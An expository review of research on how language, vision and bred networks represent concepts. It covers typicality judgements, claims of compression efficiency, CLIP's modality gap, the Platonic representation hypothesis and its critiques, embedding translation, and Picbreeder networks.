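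In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used human typicality ratings to test whether language models group and rank things as people do. They digitised data from three classic studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with the internal vectors of more than 40 models. They concluded that the models mostly reproduce the boundaries between categories but not people's judgements of how typical each item is, and that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. The evidence for the efficiency claim is much weaker than the evidence for the others.

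### Agreement on boundaries

For each item, Shani and colleagues recorded the model's input embedding, which is the fixed vector retrieved before the first layer, and the activations at each layer for a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of several provisional centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these steps until the clusters stop changing.

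They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI). It starts from the mutual information, I, between clusters and categories. Even random clusters share a little information with the categories, so AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (I − I_chance) / (I_max − I_chance)

A perfect match scores 1 and random clusters score about 0. The models averaged about 0.45 with input embeddings and 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, scored 0.60. It has only 340 million parameters but matched or outperformed models a hundred times larger. Static word embeddings scored nearly as high as the best layers of modern models, so word co-occurrence alone accounts for much of the agreement.

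The agreement is clearly better than chance, but its size is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists scores for input embeddings on each of the three datasets, and none is above 0.29. Qwen1.5-72B scores 0.02 to 0.03. The list leaves out the static word embeddings, but they could hardly raise the average to 0.45. The list also contains negative values for a related measure that can't be negative, so it may be wrong.

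### Typical and untypical members

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by calculating the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". This measure compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of their lengths. The team then compared the resulting ranking with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

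| Vectors | 1973 ratings (48 items) | 1975 ratings (552 items) | 1978 ratings (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, input embeddings | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, layer with the best clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, input embeddings | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, input embeddings | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| CLIP text encoder, input embeddings | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
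| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Most of the next-token prediction models, which the paper calls decoder models, have correlations below 0.15. BERT's correlation of 0.38 comes from the smallest dataset and disappears at the layer that separates categories best. Shani and colleagues infer that a layer suited to sorting items into categories tends to lose the order of items within each category.

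Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the boundary and typicality tests on Gemma 3 270M, a small, newer model. To check whether plain vectors were hiding the structure, they also compared words by their sparse-autoencoder features, counting two words as similar if they activated many of the same features. For most categories, the correlation with human typicality was still around zero, and the features recovered category boundaries no better than the plain vectors.

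A second experiment tested the effect of adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features without switching off those for "shovel". Wide sparse autoencoders behaved this way in an artificial setting with known features. In Gemma, adding adjectives changed the active features far more than it changes the concept for a person. Counting shared features may therefore be a poor measure of similarity, even if each feature has a sensible name.

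### Four animals and two ways to group them

The efficiency claim draws on the information bottleneck, in which distortion is the loss of information that matters for a task:

minimise I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

Here X is the item, Z is the code that replaces it, and Y is what someone wants to know about the item. If Z is the word "bird", it carries little information about which animal X is, but quite a lot about whether the animal has feathers. β sets the weight given to information about Y.

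Shani and colleagues had no separate Y, so they used the spread of the items within each cluster instead:

L = I(X; C) + β × average of ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

C is the cluster, e_i is an item's vector and ē_c is the average vector of its cluster. β is set to 1. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's cluster gives about which item it is. The second, distortion, is the average squared distance between items and their cluster's centre. A lower total counts as more efficient.

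Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with a robin at 0, a bat at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin with bat, penguin with seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin with penguin, bat with seal | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Each alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model's grouping splits four animals into two pairs, so knowing an animal's cluster gives one bit of information. Every animal is 0.5 from the centre of its pair, so the distortion, measured as the mean squared distance, is 0.5² = 0.25. The human grouping, into birds and mammals, also gives one bit, but every animal is 2 from its centre, so the distortion is 2² = 4. Adding the bit to the distortion gives 1.25 for the model's grouping and 5 for the human one, so the model's grouping is four times as efficient by this measure.

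If the positions come from people's judgements instead, with the robin at 0, the penguin at 1, the bat at 4 and the seal at 5, the human grouping scores 1.25 and the model's scores 5. The groupings are the same as before, so the result depends entirely on whose distances go into the formula. Shani and colleagues always used the model's distances.

K-means makes the comparison even more one-sided because it is designed to minimise the distortion term. For a given number of clusters, no human categories can have lower distortion than the best k-means solution. Human categories could still have a better total score if their sizes were uneven enough to lower the complexity term, but they have a large disadvantage on distortion. BERT's clusters would have the same disadvantage against Llama's in Llama's space, and vice versa. Shani and colleagues found that model clusters scored better than human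 categories at every number of clusters they tried. This shows that the groupings differ, as the AMI scores had already shown, but not that people compress less efficiently.

The paper's limitations section covers the focus on English, the quality of the human data, the choice of models and the lack of images, but not this problem. In an appendix, Shani and colleagues do call their measures a proxy and "one lens among many". Bolik and colleagues didn't repeat the efficiency test.

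L is also hard to compare between models because it depends on the scale of the vectors. If all the positions in the example were ten times larger, the best pairing would score 1 + 25 = 26, which is worse than the score of 2 for leaving each animal in its own group. L did not predict general ability either. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

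### Human names in a space based on human judgements

People look much more efficient when researchers measure distances by human judgements. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) used data on 192 pictures of household containers. 65 Dutch speakers sorted the pictures into piles, and containers that often shared a pile counted as similar. In another task, Dutch and French speakers named the containers. The researchers then calculated how far the names were from the best possible balance between complexity and accuracy.

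For people who spoke only one of the languages, the inefficiency was 0.16 in Dutch and 0.18 in French. When the researchers shuffled the containers among the names 10,000 times, the average inefficiencies were 0.29 and 0.31, and no shuffled version was more efficient than the real one. This test may favour people, since a Dutch speaker might put two objects in the same pile because they share a name. But the French names did almost as well with the Dutch piles.

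Colour allows a more direct comparison, because researchers already have a standard measure of how different two colours look. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, imagine a speaker who sees a colour and names it, and a listener who guesses the colour from the word. More colour words make the guess more accurate but the vocabulary more complex. Earlier work found that human languages come close to the best possible balance between the two.

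Imel and Zaslavsky asked 39 language models to name 330 standard colours, mostly given as three numbers. Many models used a simpler naming system than English speakers do, and their colour names often matched English poorly. Gemini 2.0 and the larger Gemma 3 models came closest to English. On this test, the better models named colours more like people instead of compressing more than people do.

In a second experiment, the models learned made-up colour words from a few examples and then named all 330 colours. A sample of those answers became the examples for the next round. The first words were random, but within about four rounds the naming systems came close to the theoretical limit on efficiency. Gemini's systems varied in complexity as much as those of human languages and were more efficient than the ones people had produced in a similar experiment. The other three models settled on simpler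 systems. This is better evidence that a model can form efficient categories, because the distances don't come from the model. However, it covers only one kind of category, and only one model did better than people.

Whether compression is optimal also depends on what it is supposed to preserve. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that training brings language models close to the information-bottleneck limit for predicting the text that comes next. A model could be near that limit and still have categories that are less useful than people's for other purposes.

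### What models answer when asked

Rosch's participants answered questions, so a model's answers are more comparable to their ratings than its vectors are. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) adapted experiments originally done with people and found only moderate typicality effects in the models of the time. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) changed the item in a prompt and measured the probability that the model assigned to the category. In nearly all categories, more typical items made the category more probable.

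*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models on Italian sentences of the form "X is a type of Y". For each category, the researchers compared how well a model predicted the sentence when X was the example people think of most readily and when it was the one they think of least readily. Llama 3.1 70B did best, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher where the two examples differed a lot than where they differed little. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, GPT-4 rated typicality directly, scoring how well books fit their genres and how well politicians' tweets fit their parties. Its ratings matched human ratings at least as well as those of the best earlier method, although it was not trained on the researchers' data.

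Language models favor the most typical answers more strongly than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of a category and compared their answers with what people say first. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer received 75% of the models' votes, counting one vote per model, but only 34% of people's. The spread of answers was equivalent to 2.2 equally popular answers for models and 8.9 for people. Models and people shared a top answer in only five categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given.

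Researchers have also compared how people and models judge similarity. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses 4.7 million judgements in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. Giving models the same task lets researchers compare their choices directly with people's, instead of comparing people's choices with a network's vectors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. For each model, they used the answers to place every object in a space of 66 dimensions, many with a clear meaning, such as "animal-related". Both models' spaces aligned strongly with the human one.

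Language models that agree with people on individual ratings may agree less on which items are similar. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models rated sentences much as people did, but the similarities between sentences calculated from the models' ratings matched those calculated from human ratings less well.

### Why answers and distances can disagree

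A model's answers don't match its own vectors very closely either. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 nouns in over 17.5 million trials. In one task, the model chose the two words most related to a given word from a list of 16. In the other, it listed five words it associated with the given word. The researchers counted words as similar if they drew similar responses, then correlated these similarities with those between the model's activations for the words.

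A model's answers predicted its word similarities with an average correlation of 0.43 when it chose from a list and 0.18 when it free-associated. Activations from the other models predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.74. Free association probably did worse because it samples so few word pairs. If a model answers "dog" with "cat", "leash" and "bark", those answers don't show how similar "dog" is to "wolf" or "bus". In the list task, every pair of words appeared together at some point.

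The choice of vectors also matters. The correlation for the list task was 0.35 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they used activations from the task's own instructions. The best layer also changed, from about 72% of the way through the network to about 30%. Shani and colleagues used input embeddings for most of their typicality results, which come before the model has processed any question.

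Cosine similarity can also hide information that is present. Activations often share a large common component, which makes all words look alike, so Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector before comparing them. Even without a common component, unrelated properties can change the ranking. Suppose the first number in a vector records how typical a bird is and the second records how often the word is a person's name:

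bird = (1, 0), robin = (0.9, 2), penguin = (0.2, 0.1)

The robin correctly scores far higher than the penguin on the first number. But its cosine similarity with "bird" is 0.41, compared with 0.89 for the penguin, because "robin" is also a name. A later layer that used only the first number could still produce the right answer.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses simple networks in which learning creates an axis for each distinction between categories. It defines an item's typicality as its position along that axis. A model could therefore represent typicality even if human ratings correlate only weakly with the cosine similarity between items and their category's name. The weak correlation shows only that typicality isn't the main determinant of that similarity. Only a causal intervention could show whether the model uses such an axis,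 and Schiekiera and colleagues suggest interventions as a next step because their own results are correlational.

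## Whether image models and text models arrive at the same structure

Researchers can compare a language model with an image model much as they compare a language model with people. They give the image model a photograph of a dog in a field and the language model its caption, then repeat this for many other pairs. If both models place dogs near wolves and far from buses, they share some relational structure.

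How to interpret a match between an image model and a text model depends on whether they were trained together. Some image and text encoders learn together, with a loss that rewards similar vectors for a photograph and its caption, so a match between them is the intended result of training. Other models are trained separately, such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and an ordinary language model. A match between those two must come from regularities in their data, similarities in their design, or chance.

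### A shared space with a gap in it

CLIP is the best-known pair of encoders trained together, and its text encoder also turns prompts into vectors for several image generators. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, explain how its contrastive training works. A batch of N photographs and their N captions allows N × N pairings, of which only N are correct. For photograph i, with vector x_i, and captions with vectors y_j, the loss is

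L_i = −log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

A second loss does the same for each caption against all the photographs. Every vector has length 1, so x · y is the cosine similarity. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, ended up at 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in weight. If the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25, the right one gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight. CLIP can therefore match photographs to captions very well without moving their vectors to the same region of the space.

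In a sample of 5,000 pairs, the photograph vectors and caption vectors occupied completely separate regions, and their averages were 0.82 apart. This separation is called the modality gap, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) notes that models of this kind still often have it.

The gap needn't harm the matching. Suppose someone adds the same vector c to every caption:

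x_i · (y_j + c) = x_i · y_j + x_i · c

The last term is the same for every caption, so it doesn't change how the captions rank for the photograph. Liang and colleagues even improved CLIP's classification on some tasks by widening the gap.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) traces the gap between image and text embeddings to the random weights with which training starts. An untrained network's outputs already lie in a narrow cone, and initialising one network 25 times produced 25 different cones. The outputs of the image and text encoders therefore start apart, and the contrastive loss keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes that the gap depends on this initial separation. Its simulation removed the separate cones and the other suspected causes, but there was still a gap at the end of training, which suggests that the contrastive loss can produce one by itself.

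### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world.

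"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect image and text models to arrive at the same structure. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer to choose from. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large ones from fitting the same data in needlessly different ways.

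There is also a mathematical argument, which resembles the one that derives a circle of months from word counts. Imagine a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one caption. A certain kind of contrastive learner gives two items a similarity of

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

up to a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and an image learner and a text learner arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues tried this with colours. Colours that occur together in photographs and colour words that occur together in text gave roughly the same layout, which also resembled how people perceive colours.

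Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a photograph can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech, and a sentence can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the information two inputs share limits how closely their representations can agree.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests its hypothesis on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. It uses the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Suppose the test counts two neighbours and the item is a captioned photograph of a dog in a field. The image model's closest photographs are of a dog on a beach and a wolf in snow. The language model's closest captions are the one for the dog on the beach and "A horse is standing in a field". The models share one of the two neighbours, so the score for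 this item is 0.5.

Huh and colleagues scored the agreement between two models by the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the models had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest scores for models trained separately were about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

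### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

A set of 1,024 image-caption pairs might contain only a handful of dogs. A dog then has the same neighbours in both models partly because the set contains nothing closer. If someone adds thousands of dog photographs with captions, the nearest neighbours might be dogs in the same pose in the image model and captions that mention the same breed in the language model. Both sets of neighbours are sensible, but the score falls to zero because they do not overlap.

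*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the set that the models search for neighbours. With the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 items. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

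Ten random choices out of 15 million would almost never overlap, so 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues don't dispute this, but identical representations would agree no matter how many items were added. Pairs of models of the same kind come much closer to this, with two language models or two vision models keeping scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in a similar test. The test getting harder therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in the image-text score.

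Agreement between image and text models stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the set, from the original test's 10 of 1,024 items (about 1%) to 150,000 of 15 million. The original test therefore measured broad groupings, in which a dog's neighbours are other animals or outdoor scenes, and gave little information about which dogs are most alike.

Wikipedia captions are often short and uninformative, so Koepke and colleagues also had a Gemini model write descriptions of around 500 words for a million images. The scores were higher with these descriptions, but they still fell as the set grew.

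It is less clear whether better language models keep getting closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues also saw only a weak to moderate trend with noisy captions, but a stronger one with detailed captions written by people. With the detailed captions, the correlation between a language model's exam scores and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. However, their test used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the trend again concerns broad groupings.

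### Agreement on categories and on the order within them

With ImageNet's category labels, researchers can examine broad and fine structure separately. Koepke and colleagues gave DINOv2 photographs from ImageNet and gave 12 language models detailed descriptions of them. They compared the resulting spaces using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the few directions in which the items vary most, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses the distances between all pairs of items. They used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling.

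| Measure | Image-text agreement, as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA, mostly broad structure | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pairs of photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, pairs within the same category | 77–85% |

Longer captions raised the agreement at first, but it stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the maximum possible. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains only part of the difference.

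When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each space, the RSA correlation between image and text was 0.75, compared with 0.55 when they kept all the patterns. The weaker patterns are consistent across models of the same kind, so they aren't noise. Six language models ordered the descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Image models and language models each seem to have a consistent fine-grained order, but the two orders differ.

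Koepke and colleagues write that the gap is largest where the structure is finest, but the last row of the table shows that agreement within categories reaches a larger share of its ceiling than overall agreement does. The ceilings may differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but some of the order within categories clearly carries over from images to text.

### Correcting the scores for chance

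A similarity score can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned about the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. First, some measures, including CKA, give unrelated vectors a positive score when each vector has many numbers and there are few items to compare. Larger models have longer vectors, so they score as more alike. Second, larger models have more layers, and researchers search across layers for the best match. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and each pair is another chance of a high score.

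Like You, Jang and colleagues, they compare each score with scores from shuffled pairings. If s is the original score and τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If shuffled image-text pairs often reach a CKA of 0.30, correcting for chance and rescaling so that the maximum is still 1 reduces a measured CKA of 0.40 to 0.14. The same correction barely changes a nearest-neighbour score, because two random sets of ten neighbours out of 1,024 rarely overlap.

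Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. The distances between neighbours also differed across models. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

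Koepke and colleagues accept the calibration but interpret the remaining agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues call it local, but they too used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, about 1% of the set. Compared with the larger tests, that is still broad structure. In their view, the neighbour score and CKA both measured the same coarse overlap, and the evidence doesn't show that neighbourhoods match more finely.

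The loss of the CKA trend is also less certain than it first appeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that calibrated CKA still rose with language model size when the activations were prepared as Huh and colleagues had prepared them, so it remains unsettled whether the overall geometry converges. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) shows why baselines are useful, as it found a higher CKA between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612).

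### The case for convergence

Neighbour scores for networks trained separately look more impressive when compared with those for networks trained together. With informative captions, Herbst and colleagues got scores above 0.3 by pairing DINOv2 or DINOv3 with separately trained text models, which is higher than the score for CLIP's two encoders. This may be partly because CLIP's loss compares photographs with captions but does not directly measure whether a photograph has the same neighbours as its caption. A newer jointly trained model scored higher than all of them, and pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

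The agreement also depends on what the pictures show. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, measured it by how well a linear model could predict one network's activations from the other's. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees lowered the agreement only slightly, but removing the objects and leaving only the background lowered it considerably. Scrambling the words of the captions also lowered it considerably when predicting text activations from image activations. Averaging the vectors of several captions for one image improved the agreement, perhaps because this cancels out quirks of individual wording.

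A model's size may matter less than how it is trained. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that two models trained separately learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. They also trained a text model with 109 million parameters on related pieces of text. Its agreement with vision models was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. The theorem's conditions are strict, and 0.184 is far from a complete match.

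#### Translating vectors without a dictionary

If two spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to fit one onto the other without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text encoders that turn a whole passage into one vector. Their system, vec2vec, is trained on a million vectors from each of two encoders, with each set computed from different passages. It learns to translate between the two sets under several constraints. Translated vectors must statistically resemble real ones from the target encoder, translating there and back must return the original vector, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages.

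The researchers then compared each translated vector with 8,192 real vectors from the target encoder and picked the closest. Between the encoders GTE and GTR, whose vectors are almost unrelated before translation, the closest vector belonged to the right passage 91% of the time. For several other pairs of encoders, the figure was 98% or more. The translated vectors also keep some information about the passages, so a stolen database of vectors can reveal the contents of private emails.

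This is strong evidence that text encoders share fine structure, at least on passages like those used for training. On medical records, the success rate between some encoders fell to 1%. Translation into CLIP's space found the right passage only 0 to 35% of the time, and translation out of it 0 to 72%. Even these tests used only text, so they provide little evidence about whether an image space has the same structure.

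#### One rotation from words to pictures

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did cross from text to images, and they tested the match by intervention. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word:

v = Jᵀ u

Here u is the vector from which the model computes the word's final score, and J describes how small changes at an earlier layer affect the last one, averaged over many inputs. They then looked for the rotation R that best carries one model's word vectors onto another's:

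minimise Σ ‖R v_A − v_B‖²

A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can succeed only if the two sets of vectors already have nearly the same shape.

In one test, researchers fitted a rotation to map word vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to those of Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. They fitted it on 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant". They then took Llama's vector for "elephant" minus its vector for "dog", rotated it and added it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen answered that the picture showed an elephant. When a picture had a dog in each half, they could change the answer for one half without changing the other in 92% of tests.

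| Receiving model and result | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector | Rotated GloVe vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B names the new object | 87% | 99% | 51% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 89% | 43% |
| ImageNet classifiers, rise in the new object's score | 3.10 | 13.5 | – |

GloVe's fixed word vectors come only from counts of which words occur together, so those counts already contain a good part of the shared shape. Qwen and the image generator SDXL had also learned from pictures paired with text. The classifiers are a more important test because they learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. A rotated vector from a language model also raised the right category's score in the classifiers, multiplying that category's odds by about 20, but the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector.

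Closely related categories shared about two-thirds of that rise. A vector for one dog breed, for example, would also raise other breeds. With this shared part subtracted, the intended category ranked above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The classifiers had also been trained on categories that people chose and named, so their training already included some human language. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without categories, did not align with language models in this test, though their activations do in other tests.

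### How both results can hold

Koepke and colleagues compared individual photographs, while Murphy and Brostow compared words, with one vector for each. A simple model shows why the first can disagree when the second agree. Suppose a photograph's vector is the sum of a part c for its category and a part p for everything particular to it, and its caption's vector has the same category part, rotated by R, and a particular part q of its own:

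image = c + p

text = R c + q

A rotation fitted on some categories will then also work for categories left out of the fitting, whatever p and q are. In a small collection, most photographs belong to different categories, so the nearest neighbours depend mainly on c and are largely the same in both models. In a collection with thousands of dogs, a dog photograph's nearest neighbours all have nearly the same c. Their order depends on p in one model and q in the other, and the two orders can differ because a caption may not mention details such as the dog's pose. Two text encoders receive the same words, so their particular parts can match as well, which is why vec2vec can identify a single passage among thousands.

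Real categories have no sharp boundary between c and the rest, and the agreement of 77 to 85% within categories means that p and q are partly related. But the model based on c, p and q fits most of the results. Image and text models trained separately share broad categories and many of the relations between them, closely enough for a vector from one to change the names or images another produces. Full convergence would also require them to put the members of a category in the same fine-grained order. Nobody has shown that they do, and the largest tests so far are evidence against it.

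Shared categories don't establish that the models have recovered the structure of reality either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no criterion for what a representation is about, so it risks mistaking correlation for representation. Shuffling the captions rules out coincidence, but it can't separate the structure of the world from the habits of the people who photograph and describe it. Photographers and writers both treat dogs as a kind of thing worth recording, so an image model and a text model trained on their work would both learn that category.

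## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

Two networks can produce the same output and have little in common internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw nearly identical pictures. One network in each pair came from selective breeding and the other from ordinary training.

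### Pictures that people bred

Picbreeder was a website, active from 2008 to about 2016, where people created pictures by selective breeding. Each picture came from its own small neural network. The network took a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and output that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position drew the whole picture.

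A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program made the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors didn't need a goal, and they could continue from pictures that others had published. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car back through pictures of a frog and an eye to one of a face, in an archive of 9,758 published pictures. Kumar and colleagues used pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

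### One skull, two networks

Breeding had left the networks with irregular wiring, and when the skull network's wiring was trained by gradient descent, training got stuck before it reproduced the skull image. Kumar and colleagues therefore rewrote each network in standard layers, without changing what it computes. They then gave a copy of the skull network random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the image's colours on a 256 by 256 grid, which produced a skull that looked the same as the original.

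A neuron in these networks has one activation for each pixel position, so a picture can show its full behaviour. In the bred skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches of fine detail, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

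Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the image after each change. In the bred skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth while the skull stays symmetric. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves it recognisable. Changing a weight in the trained network distorts the skull and destroys its symmetry. In the bred apple network, one weight swings the stem around without affecting the fruit, while weights in the trained network often change the stem, body and colour together. The published figures show selected examples, but they released the full set.

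Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network computes the same regularity separately in two or more places, where one shared computation would do. The trained skull network, for example, builds the left and right sides separately. It is entangled if things that should vary independently depend on the same parts of the network, as the apple's stem and colour do. The opposite is a unified factored representation. These definitions depend on a judgement about what should be shared and what should be separate, and the paper gives no numerical measure of fracture or entanglement.

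The trained network might have had the same tidy structure along combinations of neurons instead of single ones. To check, Kumar and colleagues displayed the directions in which each layer's activations vary most, but these looked only slightly more organised. They also changed the weights along random directions. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained network's skull still lost its shape, so a simple change of axes probably doesn't explain the difference.

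The comparison isn't quite even, though. The trained network learned from a single skull with its mouth in one position, so nothing in its data indicated that mouths open. The bred network descended from a long line of networks in which symmetry appeared before anything like a face, and people chose among variations at each step. Their choices may have supplied information, absent from the finished skull, about useful ways to vary a picture. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that fits this explanation. When the same evolutionary algorithm was set to reproduce Picbreeder images without people guiding it, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Nobody in these experiments trained a network on thousands of different skulls, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as a next step.

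### Claims and conjectures about large models

For large models, Kumar and colleagues claim only that some behaviour suggests fracture. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese each time. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. In both cases, the model seems to apply a skill to some objects but not others.

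Another possible explanation is that a model has one shared procedure for adding but fails to pass it the right numbers when the objects are animals. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that its internal structure could still be fractured, like that of the network trained to produce the skull image. Correct answers therefore can't count against the hypothesis, and looking inside the models gives better evidence.

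That evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which tracked the board using many narrow rules for particular squares instead of the general rules of the game. However, Feucht and colleagues found units in Llama-3.1-8B that are used in both ordinary and calendar sums, which is the kind of reuse that a fractured network lacks.

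Kumar and colleagues conjecture that fracture persists as models grow, and that it harms generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning. They expect it to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce. They add that more data, different architectures or changes to training might reduce it.

A post on the Emerging Scholars blog (2025) questions the link to evolution because many genes affect many traits, so natural evolution may have produced entangled genomes. This is an argument from analogy, but it is a fair reason not to credit evolution in general with what happened on Picbreeder.

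### Getting tidier networks from gradient descent

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when the network's connections are restricted. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained the other weights, which produced partly symmetric neurons. They also trained dense networks, repeatedly removed one of each pair of neurons with similar activation patterns, and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its neurons became clearly more symmetric. Three standard pruning methods didn't have this effect on networks cut to the same size, so the choice of connections matters as well as their number.

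To measure the result, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score is the share of weights that pass. The standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures, and the new method always scored above 0. However, a weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so a high score doesn't prove that the weights control separate, meaningful features.

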